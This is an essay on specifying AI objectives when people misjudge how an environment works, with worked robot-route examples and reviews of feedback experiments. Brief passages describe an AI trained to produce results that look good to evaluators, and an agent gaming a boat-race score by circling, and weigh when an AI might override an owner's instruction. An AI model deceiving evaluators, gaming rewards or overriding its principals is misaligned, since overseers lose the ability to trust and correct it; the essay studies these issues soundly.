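# Specifying what an AI should optimise when people misjudge how the environment works

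## Perceived value and practical value

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf gets its objective from people, such as a designer who writes a formula, a user who types a request, or a rater who picks the better of two results. AI alignment, the field that studies how to make such systems do what people intend, has paid much attention to how people express their wishes badly. But someone who asks for an action usually wants the result they expect from it, and if that expectation is wrong, an AI that does exactly as they ask can bring about a result they would have rejected.

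Home heating is a familiar example. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents and found that some treated the thermostat as a valve, believing that a higher setting brings heat faster. One informant, Bill, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal and said he might turn it up high to get warm fast. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held this "valve theory". Over a third of people still did in a later survey, covered in the Times-Enterprise's *Many people have no idea how to use their thermostats*. According to the theory that heating engineers accept as roughly correct, the furnace runs at one speed and the thermostat only switches it on and off, so a high setting makes the furnace run for longer without changing its speed.

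Suppose Bill has an AI assistant that controls the furnace. He comes home to a cold house, wants the room at 68°F as soon as possible, and tells the assistant to set the heat to 85°F. The room reaches 68°F no sooner than it would have with the dial at 68, and then keeps getting hotter. Bill's goal is reasonable, but he asked for the wrong setting because he misjudges what the setting does. An assistant that learned his preferences from such requests could make matters worse by concluding that he likes a house at 85°F.

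### States, actions, dynamics and rewards

Researchers usually formalise this kind of problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a task that unfolds step by step. In Van Roy's (2025) lecture notes, *Specification*, the environment is in some *state* at each step, and the agent, or decision-maker, picks an *action*. The *dynamics* give the probability $T(s, a, s')$ that the next state will be $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In Tetris, one of Van Roy's examples, the state is the current configuration of the board, and the actions are moving left, moving right, dropping the piece and doing nothing. The dynamics cover how the piece moves, how full rows vanish and which piece comes next.

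A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. For example, a service counter follows a policy if it switches to a faster, more expensive mode whenever more than ten customers are waiting.

The *reward function*, $r(s, a)$, adds what someone wants to the model by assigning a number to each state and action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a course of events. For long tasks, people often multiply each later reward by a further factor of $\gamma$, a number below 1, so that the return becomes $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$; for a short trip, they can leave $\gamma$ at 1. Because chance normally plays a part, the same policy can produce different returns. The *expected return* is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probabilities.

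Van Roy says an MDP "represents a hypothesis about how the state of an environment evolves." Two parties can hold different hypotheses about the same environment, as Bill and a heating engineer do. Let $T$ be the true dynamics and $T_H$ the believed dynamics, meaning how the person thinks the environment works.

The environment also includes more than the everyday word suggests. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts everything outside the decision maker as environment, including a robot's own legs, so beliefs about what a robot can do are also beliefs about dynamics. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, describe a user who asks a household robot for tea and supplies a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The user does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders. The action "climb" takes the robot to the top of the ladder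 under the user's $T_H$, but leaves it on the floor under $T$.

### One reward function, two expectations

Take any policy $\pi$ and work out its expected return twice, with the same reward function both times:

$$V_{\text{perceived}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,T_H}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad V_{\text{practical}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,T}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The *perceived value* is how good the person expects the policy to be. The *practical value* is how good it really is on average, by the person's own scoring. These are convenient labels for two quantities already in the mathematics, not established terms. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) explains that a policy and a set of transition probabilities together determine how likely each possible future is, so changing the transition probabilities changes those likelihoods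 without changing the reward function. In its example, people want a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly. A person who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will want it to go left, while a person who believes that the left side is a dead end will want it to go right.

Both formulas use the same $r$, so practical value still reflects what the person wants, rather than what an expert would want for them or what they ought to want. If a robot's owner hates waiting, both formulas penalise waiting equally, and only the forecast of what will happen differs.

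The definition of perceived value slightly idealises people, since it treats them as working out the consequences of $T_H$ without error. Someone can know every rule of an environment and still fail to think eight steps ahead. Mechergui and Sreedharan list such limits on reasoning, alongside false beliefs, as a reason people fail to anticipate what a goal will lead to.

Now let $\pi_H$ be the policy with the highest perceived value, the one the person would ask for. There are two gaps to keep an eye on:

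$$\text{surprise} = V_{\text{perceived}}(\pi_H) - V_{\text{practical}}(\pi_H), \qquad \text{loss} = \max_{\pi} V_{\text{practical}}(\pi) - V_{\text{practical}}(\pi_H)$$

Surprise and loss don't always occur together. Surprise is how much worse things turn out than the person expected, and loss is how much worse they turn out than they could have.

### A robot with a short route and a long one

A robot has to cross some ground with a hole in it. Reaching the goal adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1. Falling into the hole ends the trip with a total of −100, regardless of how many steps the robot has taken. The short route takes 4 steps and passes one tile at the edge of the hole, while the long route takes 8 steps and stays well clear. The robot never slips on stable ground, but on slippery ground it has a 1/3 chance of sliding into the hole from the edge tile.

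The rewards and the slip chance come from an experiment in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026), which tested whether people's beliefs about slipping change the feedback they give. The experiment used larger maps, with 6 by 12 tiles and between 12 and 25 holes, and discounted later rewards at 0.9. The example here has only two routes and no discount, to keep the arithmetic short. It resembles a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* also gives a reward of −1 per step and −100 for stepping off the cliff, and its current version includes a slippery variant.

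On stable ground the short route is worth $10 - 4 = 6$ and the long route $10 - 8 = 2$. On slippery ground the long route is still worth 2, but the short one is worth

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 6 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-100) \approx -29.3$$

The owner picks a route according to what they believe about the ground, which gives four cases.

| True ground | Believed ground | Route chosen | Perceived value | Practical value | Surprise | Loss |
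|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Short | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable | Slippery | Long | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Slippery | Stable | Short | 6 | −29.3 | 35.3 | 31.3 |
| Slippery | Slippery | Long | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

False fear loses the owner 4 and false confidence loses about 31.3, nearly eight times as much. False fear is therefore the smaller problem on a single trip, but it is much harder to discover. The fearful owner expects 2 from the long route and gets 2 on every trip, so nothing that happens gives them a reason to reconsider. Shaheen and colleagues similarly note that a risk-averse user watching an agent at work may never let it try the action that would reveal the true dynamics. The confident owner will eventually find out when a trip goes badly, though not necessarily at once, since there is a 44% chance that the first two trips over the slippery edge both go well.

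A belief can also be badly wrong without leading to a worse decision. With a slip chance of $p$, the short route is worth $6 - 106p$, which falls below the long route's 2 once $p$ exceeds about 3.8%. So an owner who puts the risk at 10% when it is really 33% still picks the right route. Kempton similarly says that the valve theory contradicts engineering knowledge but may work well in day-to-day use.

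But this sort of safety depends on which options are available. An owner who thinks the slip chance is 5% correctly chooses the long route. If someone closes that route, the owner has to choose between the short route and keeping the robot at home, which is worth 0. The short route has a perceived value of 0.7, so the owner sends the robot out, and the practical value is −29.3 as before. An AI that searches thousands of plans will change the available options far more than closing one road does.

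Small errors also add up over long tasks. If an owner believes that each edge tile carries a 1% risk and the truth is 2%, the mistake hardly matters for a single tile. Over fifty such tiles, the owner expects the robot to get across about 61% of the time, but it does so only about 36% of the time. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) proves a related result for people who perceive rewards correctly but have a distorted picture of the environment. With as few as three states and two time steps, there are dynamics and rewards for which the best policy under the distorted picture differs from the truly best one. The paper concludes from its theorems together that the discrepancy grows with the size of the environment and the length of the task. The three-state theorem alone shows only that the two policies can differ, not how often or how badly they do so in ordinary tasks.

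### Problems that resemble this one

A robot can end up in a hole for reasons unrelated to $T_H$. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes a normative problem (deciding what the target should be), an epistemic problem (finding out what people want and what actions will lead to), and a "dynamic" problem (targets that change over time, not the dynamics of an MDP). Here the epistemic problem needs to be split further into learning $r$, which describes what people want, and learning $T$, which describes what actions lead to, because a remedy for one may not help with the other.

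An owner may know the ground perfectly and still have no settled view of how much delay it is worth to avoid a one-in-three risk of losing the robot. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that a reward function can represent human preferences at all, on the grounds that some values are incommensurable (they have no common scale) and that people construct their preferences rather than consult existing ones. Where that is true, perceived and practical value are undefined, because both need an $r$ to hold fixed, and this limits the approach. Giving the person the facts is a rough way to tell whether they have false beliefs or unsettled preferences. Someone with a false fear of slipping will switch to the short route on learning that the ground is stable, with no change in what they care about, while someone who doesn't know what they want will still be undecided.

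Other owners go wrong because they cannot see what the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a summary of theoretical work on training from human feedback, explains that when training pushes an AI towards results that look good to the evaluator instead of results that are good, its performance can look better than it is. For example, an owner might know that the ground is slippery and want the long route, but only ever learn whether the robot arrived. If the robot takes the short route and happens to arrive safely, the owner will praise a choice with a practical value of −29.3. A camera would solve this owner's problem, but it would not help the owner with the false fear, who could watch every step of the long route and learn nothing about the edge. In practice the two problems mix, because people use their beliefs about how the environment works to guess what they can't see.

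People can also make mistakes when writing the reward down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers tend to think of particular training scenarios and write a reward that works in those, but fails on, say, a new type of terrain. A designer who has only tested the robot on ground without holes might leave out the −100 for falling. If a fall carries no penalty beyond the steps already taken, the written reward makes the short route worth at least 2.7 even on slippery ground, against 2 for the long one, so the robot takes the short route and goes over the edge. The designer may make this mistake despite knowing all about ice. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates inaccurate specification with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, his water and his daughter. Midas could arguably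 have seen his mistake by reconsidering the word "everything", without learning any new fact about the world.

The boundary is less clear than these cases suggest. Mechergui and Sreedharan place the failure to model the robot correctly at the heart of all value alignment problems. They argue that these problems can arise even without a reward function, when the user just names a goal and every action's outcome is certain. The tea drinker asks for tea, and the robot uses the poor leaves closest to it. This is good evidence that false beliefs cause misalignment independently of badly designed reward functions. It doesn't show that they underlie every alignment problem, because, as Mechergui and Sreedharan acknowledge, the tea drinker may just have forgotten to mention the quality of the leaves.

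The form of the instruction also matters. If the fearful owner gives the robot only the scores (10, −1 and −100) and the robot correctly models the ground as stable, the owner's false belief does no harm, because the robot calculates that the short route is worth 6 and takes it. The belief does harm when the owner gives the robot something that already reflects it, such as a route, a rule about keeping away from edges, or a preference for one plan over another. An AI that learns from such feedback and assumes the owner is right about the ground must find another explanation for the detour. Shaheen and colleagues describe the likely result: when people avoid a safe shortcut because they wrongly think it is dangerous, the AI may learn that they like longer paths.

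## Testing whether mistaken beliefs are shaping the feedback

A false belief distorts someone's feedback only if the feedback depends on the belief. For instance, a robot owner who badly underestimates the slip risk may still ask for the right route. Showing that feedback is distorted therefore requires evidence both that people misjudge the environment and that they would give different feedback if they judged it correctly. Recent experiments with AI feedback have tested whether feedback depends on beliefs, and psychologists and management researchers have documented the misjudgements for decades.

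### A trial that changed the beliefs and kept the goal

The most direct test is the trial by Shaheen and colleagues, which they presented at the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI in August 2026. Its 211 participants helped a character called Elfie the Elf plan a walk across a map to fetch a cookie without falling into a hole. The goal stayed the same, and only the participants' beliefs about the ground changed.

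The researchers drew up 20 maps and computed the best route across each for stable ground and for slippery ground. They chose maps on which the two routes shared their first three steps and then diverged widely, so that a participant's choices would reveal which kind of ground they had in mind.

They set people's beliefs in two stages, first with pictures and then with a message. Everyone saw both dry grass and ice, and was then randomly assigned one to play on. As a baseline, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a plan along a cliff edge and on a plan well away from it, and drew a route of their own. Participants then read a message that began "We have received more information!" A second random draw decided whether it described the ground as stable or as extremely slippery and sloping towards the cliffs, so some people looking at ice read that the edges were completely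 safe. After reading the message, participants rated the slip risk again.

After that, they gave feedback in three games, in random order, with five scored rounds of each. In the comparison game, they picked the better of two routes. In the correction game, they dragged points on a route Elfie had planned. In the off-switch game, they placed up to five obstacles, and Elfie kept her route up to the obstacle and replanned from there. Nobody saw Elfie carry out a plan, because watching her slip or stay upright would have changed people's beliefs halfway through.

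The feedback score measured which ground a participant's routes suited:

$$Y_{\text{raw}} = \frac{\bar d_{\text{stable}} + (125 - \bar d_{\text{slippery}})}{2}$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{stable}}$ is the average distance between the participant's routes and good routes for stable ground, and $\bar d_{\text{slippery}}$ is the same for slippery ground. The constant 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the edge of the map. Someone who plans for stable ground therefore scores near 0, and someone who plans for slippery ground scores near 125. The researchers then rescaled the scores into standard deviations.

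A mediation analysis splits the message's effect on feedback into a part that runs through the rated slip risk and a part that doesn't. The first part is the message's effect on the rating ($a$) multiplied by the rating's effect on the feedback ($b$), and the rest is the direct effect ($c'$). Negative numbers mean that the "stable" message lowered the rated risk or moved feedback towards the short route.

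| | Playing on grass | Playing on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Message → rated slip risk ($a$) | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Rated slip risk → feedback ($b$) | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect through the rating ($a \times b$), with 95% interval | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| Direct effect ($c'$) | −0.48 | −0.66 |

Adding the last two rows gives a total effect of about one standard deviation on each surface. The rated risk accounts for a little over half of it on grass and about a third on ice, although this difference could be due to chance. There was no sign that the effect depended on the type of feedback. Each surface had only about half the participants, so the analysis could have missed modest differences, but the results give no reason to expect that switching from comparisons to corrections would solve the problem.

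### Did the participants just do as they were told?

Obedience is an obvious possible explanation for the direct effect. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent it by describing the ground and never telling participants which path to choose. But one message opened with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", which are close to instructions. A participant could respond to "BE CAREFUL!" by choosing a cautious route without picturing Elfie slipping.

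Crude measurement could produce the same pattern, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations. A single rating on a five-point scale captures a belief only roughly, and any of the belief's influence that the rating misses is counted as part of the direct effect.

The part of the effect that runs through the rating is also uncertain. The random draw assigned messages, not beliefs, so a nervous temperament might lead someone both to expect slips and to prefer long routes. The baseline measures remove some of this confounding, but probably not all. An obedient participant might also have given the rating that the message suggested instead of reporting what they believed.

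The estimate of the total effect is more reliable, because it depends only on the random draw. Changing the description of the ground while keeping the goal fixed changed the feedback a lot. Even if some participants were only obeying the description, this is a problem for reward learning. An AI that ignores what people have heard about the ground will attribute the change to what they want.

The sample was narrow. About 97% of participants had ties to Arizona State University, 81% were undergraduates, and their average age was 20. Two-thirds took part for course credit and the others for $5. Randomisation still makes the comparison between messages fair, but the size of the effect may be quite different for professional raters with written guidelines, or for an owner who would have to pay for a new robot. The direction of the effect seems more likely to carry over, because people other than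 students also plan around what they think the ground will do.

Real misconceptions are usually subtler than a message saying that the ground is extremely slippery. Shaheen and colleagues also point out that planning for dangerous ground may be harder, and that this difficulty could itself have affected the feedback. They didn't train an AI on the results, so the trial shows that the feedback shifts but doesn't measure how badly a trained system would behave.

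### Beliefs about what the AI can do

People also have beliefs about the AI itself. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied these in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training an AI on people's choices between pairs of results. Their starting point is that a person who compares two clips of a car may be thinking about what the car will do after the clip ends. They model the probability of preferring clip $\sigma^+$ to clip $\sigma^-$ as

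$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\alpha \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big) + \exp\big(\alpha \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{belief}}$ is the policy that the person expects the trained AI to follow. The *advantage*, $A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s,a)$, is how much better it is to take action $a$ now and follow that policy afterwards than to follow the policy from the start. A larger $\alpha$ makes the person's choices more consistent. Strictly, $\pi_{\text{belief}}$ concerns the AI's choices and $T_H$ concerns the environment's rules, but mistakes about either can have similar results. A cliff road is a good shortcut for a steady driver and a bad one for a driver who swerves.

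Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea on 259 participants. One group first watched a simulated car drive well and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, with a faster drive and a more cautious one in each pair. All the drives were legal. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than those who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would have made the more cautious choices about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The group that watched neither video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

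This is weaker evidence than the cookie trial. Attention checks and other filters removed 113 people, and the researchers dropped eight more at random to even out the groups, which left 138. They also analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence. The videos may have changed which answers people felt sure about, so this filter could have created or hidden part of the difference. Seeing a crash might also make people warier of driving in general. As a partial check, the researchers asked which skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 scored the crash group's answers as more worried about this car's abilities.

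They then used simulated raters to see how such beliefs affect a trained AI. A robot crossed a small grid with cliffs, moving at random some fraction of the time. The raters' assumptions about that fraction could be right or wrong. When the robot never moved at random, the average return was 7.92 with raters who knew this and 1.71 with raters who assumed 30% random moves. When it moved at random half the time, the return was −7.36 with accurate raters and −10.91 with raters who assumed 10%. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, accurate raters led to a lower return (1.47) than raters who assumed it never did (3.11).

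Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage in a simple setting, where the AI stores a separate choice for each state and the raters make no random errors. If a rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 2 points can reduce expected return by up to 20 points, because the AI may return to that state repeatedly.

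### The mistakes people bring with them

In both experiments, the researchers supplied the belief. Outside the laboratory, people have their own beliefs, and they misjudge some kinds of dynamics in predictable ways.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; journal version 1989), Sterman analysed a board game about distributing beer. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each orders beer from the next player up the chain, and deliveries take several weeks. Holding a case costs $0.50 a week, and owing a case to a customer costs $1. Customers buy 4 cases a week until week 5, when demand jumps to 8 and stays there. Sterman discarded games with serious bookkeeping errors, so the 11 he kept, out of 48, if anything slightly over-represent the better players. In those 11 games, teams' costs averaged ten times what a simple ordering rule could have achieved.

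Sterman found that a formula described most players' orders well:

$$\text{order} = \text{expected demand} + \alpha\,(S' - S - \beta\, SL)$$

$S$ is the stock on hand, $SL$ is the beer already ordered but not yet delivered, and $S'$ is a target. An order can't fall below zero. $\beta$ is the fraction of the undelivered beer that the player takes into account. It should be 1, but it averaged 0.34. Sterman compares a player with a $\beta$ of 0 to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

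The players knew about the delays, so a low $\beta$ may reflect inattention rather than a false belief. Their explanations afterwards are clearer evidence of a false belief. When Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. They blamed customers for swings that their own ordering had caused. Many said they needed better forecasts of demand, which is presumably what they would ask an AI for. But even a perfect forecast wouldn't stop a player who forgets the undelivered beer from ordering too much.

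Practice helps a great deal in the beer game. Fu and Gonzalez, in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, had 20 people play the distributor 20 times each, with a computer in the other roles. The average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the last. Players who thought aloud mentioned the undelivered beer about three times as often by the end. But each player placed over a thousand orders, with prompt and visible costs, and few managers get that kind of training. The computer players also passed demand along without amplifying it as people do.

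People can misjudge even simple systems. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, showed 173 graduate students, mostly from MIT, a graph of people entering and leaving a shop each minute. Nearly all could say when the most people entered, but only 44% could say when the most people were inside, and 31% when the fewest were. The shop is fullest when the two lines cross, because until then more people are entering than leaving. However, 29% chose the minute when entries exceeded exits by the most, assuming that the number of people inside follows the same pattern as the net flow.

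In a further experiment, 32 undergraduates were told after each attempt which answers were wrong, and could leave early once they had everything right. Of those who got the fullest minute wrong at first, only 15% got it right on the second try, no better than the 16% who got it right the first time. Eventually 81% found the answer, though some may have done so by working through the notable points on the graph. The form of the question also matters, since *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* reports that most people solved such problems when they were put in words. Cronin and colleagues had replaced their graph with sentences and found no such benefit, so the error may depend on fairly fine details of wording.

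People make larger errors with exponential growth. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that in experiments from 1975, people who continued a series $y = e^{bx}$ by eye behaved roughly as if the exponent were $\beta b$, with $\beta$ typically below 0.2 (a different $\beta$ from Sterman's). If a quantity doubles at every step, a person with $\beta = 0.2$ expects it to grow by about 15% a step. After five steps they expect it to have doubled, when it has grown 32-fold.

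Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, criticises the classic experiment as flawed, but newer studies find the bias without relying on it. *Intuition and exponential growth* asked people to project an outbreak that grew by 26% a day to a true total of 999,253 cases. The median answer was 15,000. Describing the same growth as doubling every three days raised the median to 256,000. People did worse still when they estimated how many cases a slowdown to 9% a day would prevent, with a median of 8,600 against a true figure of 986,330. Most people in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* estimated a benefit from slowing an outbreak that was smaller than the gap between their own two projections. So people misjudged both the growth and the effect of slowing it, and someone who makes both mistakes is likely to undervalue plans for early action.

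Living through exponential growth doesn't seem to stop people from underestimating it. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people's predictions were still far too low during the COVID-19 epidemic, when exponential growth was constantly in the news. Graphs with a logarithmic scale made their predictions much more accurate.

Other errors survive because the people who make them never see evidence against them. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes worshippers who make a daily offering because they believe the sun would not rise without it. They have never missed a day, and the sun has always risen. The owner who wrongly fears the short route is in the same position. As a rough rule, experience corrects a mistake when people act on it often and soon see a bad result that they can trace to their own action. The beer players saw plenty of bad results but blamed their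 customers instead of their own actions.

Asking people how much help they need is a poor test for mistaken beliefs. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) found that what people would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much that help would improve their answers.

### A test to run before trusting the feedback

A team that collects feedback can run a small experiment to check whether people are mistaken about the environment and whether the mistake affects their feedback. The robot with the short and long routes can serve as an example.

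1. **Choose decisions that a belief could tip.** The long route becomes the better one once the chance of slipping exceeds 3.8%. Descriptions with slip chances of 0% and 33% fall on either side of that line. Descriptions with 10% and 33% don't, so even a rater who relies entirely on the description should give the same answer to both.
2. **Ask for forecasts separately from preferences, and in numbers.** "If the robot took this route 100 times, how often would it fall in?" is better than a five-point scale. Put the question on its own page and leave it out for half the raters, since it may itself make people think about falling.
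3. **Vary the description at random and keep the goal fixed.** Give every rater the same scores for arriving, for each step and for falling. Ask one group to suppose that the edge is stable and another to suppose that it is slippery, and tell a third group nothing. The word "suppose" avoids deceiving anyone. Leave out warnings and reassurance.
4. **Add choices that the description shouldn't affect.** Offer a short and a long route that both stay far from the edge, and state in both descriptions that the ground there is safe. Raters who read about ice and then prefer the long route even here are probably reacting to the tone of the message.
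5. **Collect the usual kind of feedback and compare the groups.** If half the raters choose the long route under one description and 70% under the other, a test with about 90 raters per group, one answer each, has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

Comparing the robot's real record with the forecasts of the group that read no description shows whether raters are mistaken. Comparing the two groups that did read a description shows whether such a mistake would affect the feedback. A team needs both results before it blames false beliefs, because raters' feedback can depend on their beliefs about the ground even when those beliefs are correct.

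| Forecasts | Feedback | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Differ between descriptions | Differs | Feedback depends on beliefs about the ground, unless the unaffected choices differ too |
| Differ | Doesn't differ | Beliefs in this range have little influence on these choices, if there were enough raters |
| Don't differ | Differs | Raters are obeying the message, or the forecast question is too crude |
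| Don't differ | Doesn't differ | The description didn't get through, so the test is uninformative |

Only the second row is a useful null result, and even then the team should look at the range of effects consistent with the data, not just whether the difference is significant. If that range is narrow, the team can conclude that changing this belief by this much hardly affects these raters' answers to these questions. This doesn't show that the raters are right about the ground. Other beliefs, such as how well the robot brakes, could still influence their answers, and so could this belief on a map where the routes are closer in value.

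An average can also stay the same when individual raters change their answers. If the word "slippery" leads some raters to choose the long route and others to choose the quickest way to get the robot off the ice, the two changes may cancel out. Comparing each rater's answers before and after the description would show this.

Unchanged forecasts are even harder to interpret. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of data on how people revise their beliefs about AI, warns that an unchanged report may mean an unchanged belief, a change too small for the scale to register, or a change the person had no reason to report. A rater who has learned to keep robots away from edges may also accept that this ground is stable, forecast no falls, and still choose the long route out of habit. The test would then find no effect of belief, even though an old belief about slippery ground explains the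 rater's answer.

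## Choosing what the objective should track

A team may know that people are wrong about the ground and still not know what the robot should do about it. Suppose the fearful owner asks for the long route while the robot has good evidence that the ground is stable. Telling the robot to do what the owner "intended" doesn't settle the matter because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out, an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless someone picks one of these beforehand, almost any bad result can count as "unintended" afterwards. Writing the objective as a reward function doesn't settle it either, since according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a reward function can encode any of the usual targets, depending on how the AI learns it.

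The AI could follow the instruction as given. It could maximise perceived value, choosing whatever looks best given how the person believes the environment works. It could maximise practical value, choosing whatever best achieves the person's terminal goals (the things they want for their own sake) given how the environment actually works. Or it could aim for informed endorsement, doing what the person would want once they understood the situation, even if understanding it changed their goals.

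The two-route example shows how these targets differ. As before, the short route is worth 6 on stable ground and −29.3 on slippery ground, and the long route is worth 2 on both. The table gives the route the AI would take for each of four owners, and that route's practical value by the owner's current scores.

| Owner | Instruction | Perceived value | Practical value | Informed endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
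| Fearful: wrongly thinks stable ground is slippery, asks for the long route | Long (2) | Long (2) | Short (6) | Short (6) |
| Confident: wrongly thinks slippery ground is stable, asks for the short route | Short (−29.3) | Short (−29.3) | Long (2) | Long (2) |
| Careless: thinks the slip chance is 5% when it is 33%, asks for the short route | Short (−29.3) | Long (2) | Long (2) | Long (2) |
| Future walker: knows the ground is stable, asks for the short route | Short (6) | Short (6) | Short (6) | Long (2) |

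The careless owner reasons badly even from their own belief, because a 5% slip chance makes the short route worth only 0.7. Maximising perceived value corrects this reasoning but not the belief. The future walker has no false belief about the ground, but has never walked beside the robot. If they knew what it was like, they would enjoy it, and each step would add half a point instead of subtracting one. The long route would then be worth 14 and the short one 12.

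### Doing what the person asked or would have chosen

Owners can check whether an AI has followed an instruction. An owner who asks for the long route and sees the robot set off along it knows that the robot is working, even without knowing anything about ice. If the trip goes badly, the owner knows which instruction to change. If the robot takes the short route instead, the owner can't tell whether it has better information or is faulty. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) draws a similar lesson from the economics of delegation, which is that an AI with a perfectly specified objective can still be misaligned if people cannot effectively monitor or verify what it produces.

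Few people want an AI to follow instructions completely literally, though. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) reports a fairly clear consensus against this among technical researchers, and cites an agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles without finishing the race. Instructions also don't cover every situation. If someone has closed the long route, "take the long route" doesn't tell the robot what to do instead. The robot can then choose by perceived value. If its owner puts the chance of slipping at a third and would rather keep it at home than send it along the edge, it stays at home.

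People may also value making the choice themselves. The economist Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), assigned free choice a "procedural utility" $V$. If the best option is worth $W^*$, a person may just as permissibly take one worth $W^{**}$, as long as

$$W^{**} + V \ge W^*$$

Harsanyi was arguing that morality shouldn't regulate how people spend every hour, but the formula is useful here too. Letting the fearful owner have their way loses 4 points, so it is justified if being able to choose is worth at least 4 points to them. For the confident owner, it would have to be worth at least 31.3. This argument is not an objection to practical value, because if an owner dislikes being overruled, that dislike belongs in their reward function, and an AI that leaves it out has misunderstood what they want.

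Perceived value also becomes more dangerous as the AI gets better at planning. The confident owner asked for a route they had thought of themselves. An AI that searches every route for the one the owner would like best might find a 3-step path over two edge tiles. The owner, who thinks nothing can slip, would value it at 7, a point more than the short route. Its practical value is

$$\tfrac{4}{9}\times 7 + \tfrac{5}{9}\times(-100) \approx -52.4$$

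So the AI's skill has made the owner's mistake much more expensive.

### Getting the person what they want

Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes a man called Ron who has pneumonia and wants medicine B, which he believes is the best treatment. In fact, medicine A is the best and B would do almost nothing. Ron presumably wants B only because he wants to recover, so an AI that gave him B would do what he asked but would barely help him recover.

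A comment on a LessWrong essay co-written by crazy88 describes how an AI might avoid this. The AI models how the person makes decisions, separates their terminal values from their factual beliefs, and reruns the model with its own factual beliefs in place of theirs. If someone is about to drink bleach that they think is water, an accurate model of their decisions predicts that they will drink it. Once the AI's beliefs replace theirs, the same model predicts that they would choose water.

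Practical value requires few philosophical assumptions as a target because it corrects only the instrumental mistakes people make in pursuing what they already value. *On the limits of idealized values* accepts that people can make such mistakes, though it is sceptical about giving special authority to what a hypothetical, improved version of someone would want. But this target still requires the right reward function, and some researchers deny that a single true one exists.

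Maximising true value also requires a good model of the environment. An AI has no access to the true dynamics $T$, only to its own model $\hat T$, so it still maximises perceived value, but with its own beliefs in place of the person's. If its model is worse than the person's on the points that decide the choice, it only replaces the person's mistakes with its own. This can happen even when the AI is better informed overall. It might predict the weather, the traffic and the battery life far better than the owner and still not know that the edge tile ices over in the evening. People can sometimes correct an AI's model on such points.

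How much better the AI's model must be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the owner asks for the long route because they think the slip chance is a third, the AI thinks it is zero, and one of them is right. Let $q$ be the probability that it is the AI. Switching to the short route gains 4 points if the AI is right and loses 31.3 if it is wrong, so it pays only when

$$4q > 31.3(1-q), \quad \text{or } q > 89\%$$

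If the two swap beliefs, the owner asks for the short route and the AI's beliefs favour the long one. Switching gains 31.3 if the AI is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile once $q$ exceeds 11%. An AI therefore needs much less evidence to overrule people for the sake of caution than to save time, at least when accidents are as harmful as they are here.

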